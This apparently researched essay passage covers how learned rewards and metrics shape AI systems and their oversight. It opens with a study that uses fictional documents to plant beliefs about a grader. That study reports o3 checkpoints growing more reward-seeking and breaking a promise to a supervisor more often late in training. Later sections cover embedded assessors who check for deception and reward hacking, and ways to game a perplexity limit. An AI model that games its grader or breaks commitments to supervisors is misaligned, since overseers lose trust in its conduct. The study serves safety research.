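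Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score will act alike whenever the grader rewards helping. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false information about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders want double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the copies follow the grader, the first will use single quotation marks more often than the second:

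grader gap = rate when the grader wants single and the leaders want double − rate when the grader wants double and the leaders want single

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap on one feature of code rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it.

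They then applied the method to four stages of one training run for OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. When two of the others conflicted, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told it.

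Quotation marks don't matter much, but honesty does. In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, give these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done |
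|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it learned from the documents. When the grader rewarded finishing the task, documents in which OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty hardly changed this rate. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version almost always kept its promise, even though the leaders in the documents wanted the task done. The results were similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify official reports.

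This evidence comes from one training run of a model that is now old, and the versions tested had not received OpenAI's usual pre-release safety training. Most of the tasks were short. The rise was clear on two of the four main programming tests but mixed on the others, perhaps because the models didn't always recall the documents. Newer models show signs of something related. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

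If the trend holds more widely, the details of the grader will matter more as developers do more reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model will be honest only where it expects the grader to reward honesty, even if the company's constitution or Model Spec puts honesty first. The people who write the automatic tests and weight the reward signals would then have more influence over the model's behaviour than the people who write the principles. Release tests would also become less informative, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a grade could get the same score as one that behaves well regardless.

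## What studies of quantification say about the authority of numbers

OpenAI let good test scores outweigh its expert testers' doubts when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Organisations gave numbers this kind of authority long before reward models existed. Historians, sociologists and anthropologists have tried to explain why in science and technology studies, a field that examines how experts produce knowledge and how other people come to accept it.

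The best-known explanation comes from the historian Theodore Porter. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that experts tend to adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their discretion, rather than when they are powerful and sure of their methods.

### Army engineers and their opponents

One of Porter's cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, waterways and flood defences. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. In 1936 Congress passed a law allowing flood-control projects only if the Corps found that their benefits exceeded their costs. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter, who saw this law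 as a heroic attempt by Congress to restrain "its own bad habits".

The law didn't change much at first. Porter (1996) explains in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that the congressmen who supervised the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at its calculations. Closer scrutiny came from electricity companies, which objected to power from public dams, and railways, which objected to public waterways. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it forecast freight, what savings it expected over other transport, and which interest rate it assumed.

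The interest rate alone could decide whether a project qualified. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. At 3 per cent interest, those benefits are worth $12.9 million today, or 1.29 times the cost, so the dam qualifies. At 5 per cent, they are worth $9.1 million, or 0.91 times the cost, so it doesn't. The companies won few of these fights, but after their questions the Corps found it very hard to defend a decision by appealing to its own discretion.

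A quarrel between two federal agencies caused even more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency depended on the balance between the dam's irrigation and flood-control benefits. But the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid another, officials worked towards uniform methods and increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in.

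The engineers gave up some of their independence and their traditional ways of planning, and American accountants lost something similar. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leading accountants argued that figures alone are often misleading and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgment. But government regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a federal agency from dictating everything. An auditor who suspects that a firm with a healthy balance sheet is about to go bankrupt will not usually say so in the printed accounts.

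Porter relies on a few detailed histories. The timing in the Corps's case supports him, because the engineers spelled out their methods mainly when opponents challenged their figures. But spending on water projects also grew enormously after 1936, which would have called for more orderly methods anyway. A few cases can show that distrust sometimes produces numerical rules, and how it does so, but not how often this happens or whether distrust explains any particular practice in AI.

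### Mechanical objectivity

The engineers and accountants were pushed towards what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, which means following fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgment. In *Objectivity* (2007), Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced the same ideal among scientists by comparing several centuries of scientific atlases, books of standard images from which people learn to recognise plants, bones or crystals.

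Eighteenth-century atlas makers usually drew an ideal specimen, correcting the flaws of the real ones in front of them. From the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such correction as a temptation to resist, and wanted images made by cameras and strict procedures instead. The physicist Arthur Worthington had spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neatly symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, the splashes were lopsided, and he realised he had been tidying them up. In the twentieth century, many scientists returned to trained judgment, because reading a mechanically produced image still takes skill.

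Objectivity in this sense means restraining the investigator, and an objective result can still be false. A reward model can follow its training procedure exactly and still misrepresent what people want, as in the route example with the missing school. Atlases are also an unusual source, since their makers had to explain in prefaces how they had chosen the pictures, and everyday laboratory work may have been less principled.

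Rules never fully restrain judgment. Porter writes that accountants make many "surreptitious acts of judgment" while appearing to do routine sums. He regards rule-following as a matter of degree and doesn't conclude that the rules are a sham. An accountant who has to use standard categories has less freedom than one who can write whatever she thinks.

### Agreeing on what to count

Someone has to decide what the cases are before anyone can apply a rule to them. The French statistician Alain Desrosières made this point in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), a history of the national statistical offices of France, Britain, Germany and the United States. Statisticians have to sort people into classes before they can count them, and officials, employers and unions may disagree about the classes. Once enough institutions use a class such as "the unemployed", people treat it as a plain fact.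 But someone who did one hour of paid work last week and wants a full-time job counts as employed under the usual international definition. Counting such people as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate even if no one lost a job.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) ran into this difficulty when it used counts to study what researchers mean by "values" when they say they are aligning AI with human values. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on human preferences and the InstructGPT paper. From 576 papers that cited these, they kept 94 that seemed to be seriously about values, and two readers answered a list of questions about each one. They found that 79 per cent of the papers did not define or describe values, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, and 82 per cent used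 preferences as a stand-in for values. Nine in ten did not say whose values they meant.

Smart and colleagues often disagreed about what counts as defining a value. Two readers gave the same answer 75 per cent of the time, but two people answering at random, each saying "no" for 79 per cent of papers, would agree about 67 per cent of the time. Readers agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53 per cent of papers treat them as fixed is unreliable. They agreed much more often, 89 per cent of the time, on whether a paper treats values as measurable. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, though the 15 figures they list average 70 per cent.

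The choice of starting papers also affects the result. Three of the four are about training on human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues do not claim that their survey is objective, but their figures for measurability and preferences are still good evidence that researchers in this part of the field often measure values before defining them.

### When people change to suit the measure

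*Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how American law schools changed after the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them. It draws on observation and more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students. Many schools had moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high admission-test scores, because the ranking counted the scores. Some put applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. Others gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the schools' employment rates.

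Espeland and Sauder use the term reactivity for people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Some of the changes law schools made in response to rankings were tricks, but the shift in scholarships altered who could afford to study law. Interviews can show why deans made these decisions, but they are weaker evidence of how much the rankings changed legal education overall, since tuition fees and the job market were changing too. Law schools also faced an unusually dominant ranking, so a field with several competing rankings might react less.

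Reactivity is more direct in machine learning because developers deliberately train models to raise a number. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that AI benchmarks help shape the systems they are supposed to describe. One of her examples is the chart OpenAI used to present InstructGPT. It shows a single "win rate" against an earlier model, which combines the judgments of annotators who disagreed about what makes a good answer. A developer who trains the next model to raise that rate is optimising for a mixture of preferences that perhaps no single annotator held.

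### Inside annotation firms and data science teams

The historical studies concern officials and professionals, while fieldwork on machine learning reaches people with much less power. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for other firms. Clients set the categories and managers passed them down to the annotators, who were expected to see the images as the client did. Most people there treated this as the natural way to work, even when the categories were arbitrary. Researchers often blame biased labels on annotators' personal opinions rather than on categories imposed in this way.

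If annotators typically apply the client's categories, recruiting a more diverse group of them would change less than one might hope. But the study covers two companies labelling images, and practice varies. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "harmful" meant.

For *Trust in Data Science* (2018), Samir Passi and Steven Jackson spent six months with a company's data science team. They found that colleagues often disputed what a number meant, whether the data behind it were credible, whether to believe a result that contradicted their experience, and whether to rely on a model that nobody could inspect. A high accuracy score did not settle these questions. The data scientists and business staff had to negotiate trust in a number by arguing, checking and explaining.

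This complicates Porter's account, in which numbers mainly reassure people at a distance. People who work closely with a number may know its weaknesses well and argue about them freely, while outsiders see only the final figure. But the study covered one company, and the researchers could observe only the arguments that people were willing to have in front of them.

### How far the comparison holds for learned rewards

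Learned rewards resemble the Corps's calculations in some ways. Like the Corps's engineers, developers face people who distrust their discretion, such as the critics who asked Stuart Russell whose values he meant to put into machines. Developers also use rules, such as a majority vote among annotators or a fixed formula for turning choices into scores, where somebody might otherwise exercise judgment.

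Porter's history of statistics describes a bitter disagreement between R. A. Fisher and his rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson about how to test a hypothesis. Psychologists and other social scientists then wrote textbooks that blended the two sides' approaches and presented the result simply as "statistics", and students learned that departing from the protocol was sloppy or dishonest. The Bradley-Terry formula has a somewhat similar standing in RLHF, where researchers adopted it largely by convention and newcomers can easily take it for part of the method.

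The analogy with cost-benefit analysis is weaker in other respects. An opponent of a dam could find the interest rate in the calculation and argue that it was too low. Nobody can do this with a reward model, because it has millions or billions of parameters and no line giving the value of an apology. The training procedure is a rule, but it doesn't produce a rule that anyone can read. Cost-benefit analysts who agree on every input should also get the same ratio, whereas the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical comparisons ranked words differently because they started from different base models.

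The Corps was also a public agency that had to answer hostile questions in Congress, whereas AI companies are private and can choose what to disclose. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, which is more than most outsiders can do. Buyers don't always press for evidence either. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives based on the company's claim that its method aligned them with human values, which nobody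 had independently evaluated.

The most important difference may be that outsiders forced uniform methods on the engineers and accountants, who lost real discretion as a result. AI developers choose their own aggregation rules and can change them at will, so the rules restrain them much less.

Distrust may also not be what drives AI companies towards numbers. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec openly state the companies' own intentions rather than presenting them as the result of a calculation. OpenAI's score for political bias fits Porter's account better, since the company introduced it by saying that people need to be able to trust ChatGPT to be objective. And engineers had a good technical reason to learn rewards from comparisons, because nobody could write down a formula for a behavior such as a backflip.

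### What numbers let outsiders do

Numbers can also make decisions easier to challenge, so these studies are not a case against counting. In the Corps's early years, the alternative to cost-benefit analysis was patronage, with congressmen winning dams for their districts. The cost-benefit ratio did not end patronage, but it gave opponents something definite to attack. Porter notes that they often used the new standard themselves, by challenging the Corps's numbers. They would have had little to challenge if the engineers had cited only their own experience.

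Standard measures often shift power towards outsiders. Statistical tests of new drugs gave American regulators a way to control drug companies, and school tests helped reassure parents who suspected that a teacher was holding their child back. Doctors and teachers lost some independence as a result, and whether that was good depends on how well they had used it.

Porter uses taxation to show what unrestrained judgment would involve. Officials could drop the tax code and tell each person what she ought to pay, based on her circumstances. This might even work better than the rules. But decisions would differ from town to town, and people would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power.

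Critics of numbers also have to say whose judgment they would trust instead. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that countries with a hereditary aristocracy do not really need statistics, because aristocrats grow up learning to govern. Few people would now accept that alternative, and trusted officials can also fail badly. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attributes Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds.

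People can use numbers to expose favouritism in AI in the same way. Critics of Chatbot Arena could count the private versions that Meta had tested there, which allowed them to argue that the site favoured large companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic selected these measures and supplied the first figures, so they are not independent evidence. But a published figure can later turn out to be wrong in a way that a general assurance cannot. Anthropic also says that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such metrics.

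### Making the assumptions testable

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach suggest a way to keep using numbers while still questioning them. They borrow methods that social scientists use to measure constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Researchers define the construct, write down the assumptions that connect it to something observable, and then test those assumptions. For instance, income is only one possible measure of social class, and it would misclassify a retired judge who lives on a small pension.

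The table applies some of their tests to a reward model that is supposed to measure how harmless an answer is.

| Test | Question for the reward model |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the same answer get a similar score after a trivial change in wording? |
| Content validity | Do the training comparisons cover every kind of harm in the definition? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other careful measures of harmlessness? |
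| Discriminant validity | Do the scores also rise with something irrelevant, such as politeness? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to assistants and users when developers train on the scores? |

AI systems can fail even the easiest of these tests. In May 2022 Johnson asked LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, nearly equivalent questions about family. Its answers changed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A researcher who asked only one version could have reported the answer as LaMDA's view of family when it mostly reflected her wording. Johnson's World Values Benchmark therefore averages over paraphrases. It also compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers in an international survey, so that disagreement stays visible.

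Testing for consequences would have caught the harm at the law schools, where the scores may have been accurate but using them did damage. The approach also answers part of the complaint by Smart and colleagues, because a researcher who has to define values before measuring them cannot quietly substitute preferences. Smart and colleagues might reply that some values lose their meaning when turned into numbers. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, one on which people will keep disagreeing for good reasons. In such a case, tests can show that a reward model doesn't measure what its developer says it measures, but people still have to argue about whether the developer chose the right thing to measure.

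### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026 AI companies began discussing a shared number for a much larger decision, namely when to stop making models more capable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform common safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text after pretraining:

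perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

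A common measure could prevent a dispute like the one over the Kings River, where each agency trusted its own method, but it leaves much undecided. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders endorsed perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" without saying where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

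In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning and companies could game it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively for capability. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, the stage in which o3 had become more inclined to please its grader. They could also use the waiting time to invent better training methods.

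Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company might game a limit on perplexity. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some real text a probability of zero. Less blatantly, a model with a perplexity of 4 could learn to give one ordinary token in a hundred a probability of 10⁻³⁰. This would raise its perplexity to about 7.9, although it would predict everything else as well as before. Auditors would probably notice this trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained its models to predict several tokens at once.

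Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because it would slow development and companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. They think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to make a convincing case for safety. They support a limit only if a reasonable third party decides whether companies have complied, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

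## Whether claims of objectivity weaken oversight

Overseers such as regulators, auditors, government buyers, journalists and company boards may ask fewer questions about a developer's own choices if the developer says its system's values come from data. They may also find it harder to say who is responsible for the results. But they might question those choices just as closely, and a claim of objectivity might even make them more suspicious. When Stuart Russell proposed learning values from people, critics asked whose values he meant, and Edwards wrote a sceptical article in response to OpenAI's talk of objectivity.

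A claim of objectivity could weaken oversight in three ways. Overseers may defer to numbers, developers may leave choices unrecorded because they seem merely technical, and companies may blame the process when something goes wrong. Any of these could happen without the others.

### Deference to numbers

People trading off two qualities tend to favour the option that does better on whichever quality is shown as a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues found this in 20 of the 21 experiments in *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), which had more than 23,000 participants in all; the remaining experiment tested a possible explanation. In one of the 20, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper hotel with a lower one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as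 rows of stars. The expensive hotel received 51.6 per cent of the choices in the first group and 33.0 per cent in the second.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of this effect to numbers being easier to compare. It weakened when they made the numbers harder to process, and it was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, whatever their actual skill. Participants don't seem to have taken a number as a sign that a quality mattered. In a similar choice between restaurants, 72 per cent called cost more important than travelling time when they saw cost as a number, and 76 per cent still chose cost when they saw travelling time as a number instead.

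When OpenAI decided to release the flattering GPT-4o update, it had figures from an A/B test, while its expert testers could say only that the model felt slightly off. This one decision can't show that the difference in format affected the outcome. But when Chang and colleagues asked people which employee to promote, those who saw a mix of words and numbers chose differently from those who saw only words or only numbers. As a simple precaution, a company could therefore report its testers' doubts as a count, such as seven out of ten testers, next to the test scores.

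Numbers can also change how much people care about the thing measured. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and about government loans. An algorithm's risk scores improved the participants' predictions. But in the loan decisions the scores also made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. A risk score is a prediction, but how much risk to accept is a question of values, and participants changed their answer to it without anyone asking them to. A board that sees a precise score for harmful answers and no score for needless refusals could become more cautious in the same way.

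People don't always defer to algorithms, however. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found, by contrast, that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave such advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Professional auditors might resist in the same way, so experiments on the public may overstate how far auditors would defer.

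*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) may be the most relevant of these studies. It found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, and that describing a task as more objective increased their trust. A company that presents a value judgment as a measurement could therefore gain trust that people would otherwise withhold. The study supports the hypothesis indirectly, because the participants were deciding whether to use an algorithm and had no duty to inspect one.

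No participant in these experiments was told that a system had learned its values from human preferences. Researchers could test the effect of that claim by giving two groups of auditors the same technical description of a pipeline with different introductions. One group would read that the assistant learned its values from 1,000 people, and the other that the company chose the values and paid 1,000 people to apply them. The researchers would count each group's questions about instructions, filtering and aggregation, then ask who was responsible for a harmful answer. If the two groups responded alike, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for auditors who can read the technical details.

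### Blaming the process

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, explain how a person can use a process to avoid answering for a decision. In their first example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows oppose the subject. When her colleagues complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

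In simplified form, someone launders their agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They give another person, organisation or process a real part in causing what happens there.
3. They present that other party's part as neutral, reliable or otherwise to be trusted.
4. This obscures how much they caused themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for events they are responsible for.

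Abolishing the subject may have been the right decision, but Rubel and colleagues argue that the deeper wrong is to the chair's colleagues, who can't demand her real reasons because they believe only the committee's reasons matter.

Annotators can serve the same purpose as the committee. A company meets all five conditions for laundering its judgment if it tells annotators which political jokes to mark as offensive, drops annotators who disagree, and answers complaints by saying that ordinary people decided. The InstructGPT researchers could have run the same pipeline without laundering their judgment, because they openly called the preferences their own.

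Rubel and colleagues draw the same kind of distinction between two of Uber's practices. Uber's app reminded drivers when they were close to an earnings goal, which encouraged them to keep driving. Uber was open about why it sent these reminders, so Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering. The app also told drivers when it expected fares to rise. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, said of these fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had built the system that raised fares when demand was high, and it used the prospect of higher fares to get drivers onto the road. A developer who says that an assistant learned a habit from users' preferences may be making a similar statement, which can be true while leaving out who chose the users, the question and the formula.

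In 2017, ProPublica journalists found that advertisers on Facebook could target a group called "Jew hater", a category that an algorithm had created from what users wrote in their profiles. Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept this but still call the case agency laundering, because the explanation directed attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to run it with little supervision. They expect people to dispute how much responsibility Facebook had. If they are right about the laundering, a developer could launder its agency over a bias that nobody at the company had noticed.

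A company that uses data to train a model can still take responsibility for how the model behaves. OpenAI did so for the flattery in GPT-4o, instead of blaming the users who had clicked thumbs-up.

Delegation can also be genuine. Rubel and colleagues describe a second chair who also wants to abolish the subject and knows that any full committee would vote her way because the subject has so few supporters. She leaves the decision to a committee anyway, because she believes that departments should govern themselves democratically. She still has to explain why she formed the committee, but the decision about the subject really is the committee's. So predicting the result isn't enough to make delegation a sham. The first chair, by contrast, picked members to get her result and avoid answering for it.

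By this standard, a developer could legitimately delegate a decision to a randomly chosen panel of the public if it let the panel reach an unwelcome answer and then acted on that answer. OpenAI openly kept the final decision in its 2025 consultation on its Model Spec, so the consultation was neither delegation of this kind nor laundering. A company that ran the same consultation but announced only the changes it adopted would come much closer to laundering.

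An outsider who sees only the committee's vote can't tell the two chairs apart. That requires knowing how each chair chose the members, what she told them, and what she would have done with a different result. Overseers of an AI company need the same information about its annotators, so they depend on what the company wrote down.

### What European regulators can ask to see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to keep some of these records. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, their key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must also describe where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. A strict regulator could read these requirements as covering most of the decisions in an RLHF pipeline, from the choice of annotators to the rule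 for combining their answers.

Few people will see the documentation required by Annex XI of the EU's AI Act. Providers must give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and the authorities must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, without the design rationale. The public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the Annex XI documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

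These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, that power is only four months old, so it is too soon to judge how much detail the AI Office will insist on.

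Oversight depends heavily on how much detail developers disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form with a sample description of a training process. In the sample, an imaginary developer trains its model on a dataset of human preferences to align it with human values. A regulator couldn't learn from this answer whose preferences these were or what the annotators had been asked to favour. The form also has a separate entry for how and why the developer made its key design choices, so the AI Office has grounds to press for more detail. If it accepted the short answer, though, a developer could meet its legal duty to explain design choices with a description that hides them.

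Everyone else depends on what AI companies choose to publish, and these companies have been publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may reflect new criteria and newly included companies. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, so at least one developer can disclose that much.

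Training data and the amount of computing power used were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Claims of objectivity don't explain the secrecy about computing power, which is not a value judgment. Competition probably explains most of the secrecy about both. The missing records seriously hinder oversight, but they are weak evidence that claims of objectivity do so, since companies would have reasons to withhold annotators' instructions even if they never called their methods data-driven.

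### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has given companies a commercial reason to describe their models as neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies should buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

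The White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies in December 2025 to write these principles into their contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Its guidance tells agencies to collect basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, and lets them ask for more information about training and bias tests. The order discourages demands for model weights and other sensitive technical data.

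The word "intentionally" could encourage the kind of account that the hypothesis predicts. A developer that writes a political rule into its policy has encoded a judgment intentionally. If its annotators happened to lean the same way instead, the model might produce the same output, but the developer would have a better defence. It could say that the model picked up the leaning from the data, even if it chose those annotators.

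But the order also rewards openness, because it allows ideological judgments that users can readily find out about. A company could meet that condition by publishing its values, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Which of these incentives is stronger will depend on what agencies accept as proof of compliance. The order's standard includes a political judgment that many Americans would dispute, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. If an agency asked vendors how they had defined and tested neutrality, rather than only whether their models were neutral, it could see such disputes and challenge the vendors' answers.

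### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. These assessors will see more than the public does, so it matters whether their job includes reviewing choices about values.

Anthropic has given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Evaluators will examine the evidence and publish their conclusions about the risks of building Anthropic's models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according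 to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing in that review, but it heavily redacted METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. Assessors with deeper access see more secrets, so a company has more to remove from their reports. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't examine that evidence to choose among them.

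Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the assessors' role more broadly. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he wrote that they should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A review of a training pipeline could cover annotators' instructions and reward models. But checking whether a pipeline produces the values a company intended is a different task from asking how the company chose those values and whom it consulted.

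Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it isn't meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, though its willingness to report the redactions is evidence that it doesn't simply protect Anthropic.

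OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations had agreed to take part in a first phase. The table shows their main tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests may have missed |
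| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these tasks covers whose preferences OpenAI trains on or what it tells annotators to favour, though two come fairly close. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, which requires looking at what training rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a review of the scope and quality of the company's alignment tests. Someone reviewing scope might notice that a company doesn't test for a particular fault, such as the flattery OpenAI missed in 2025.

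The terms limit what the public will learn. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve which staff take part. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment, and can disclose what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

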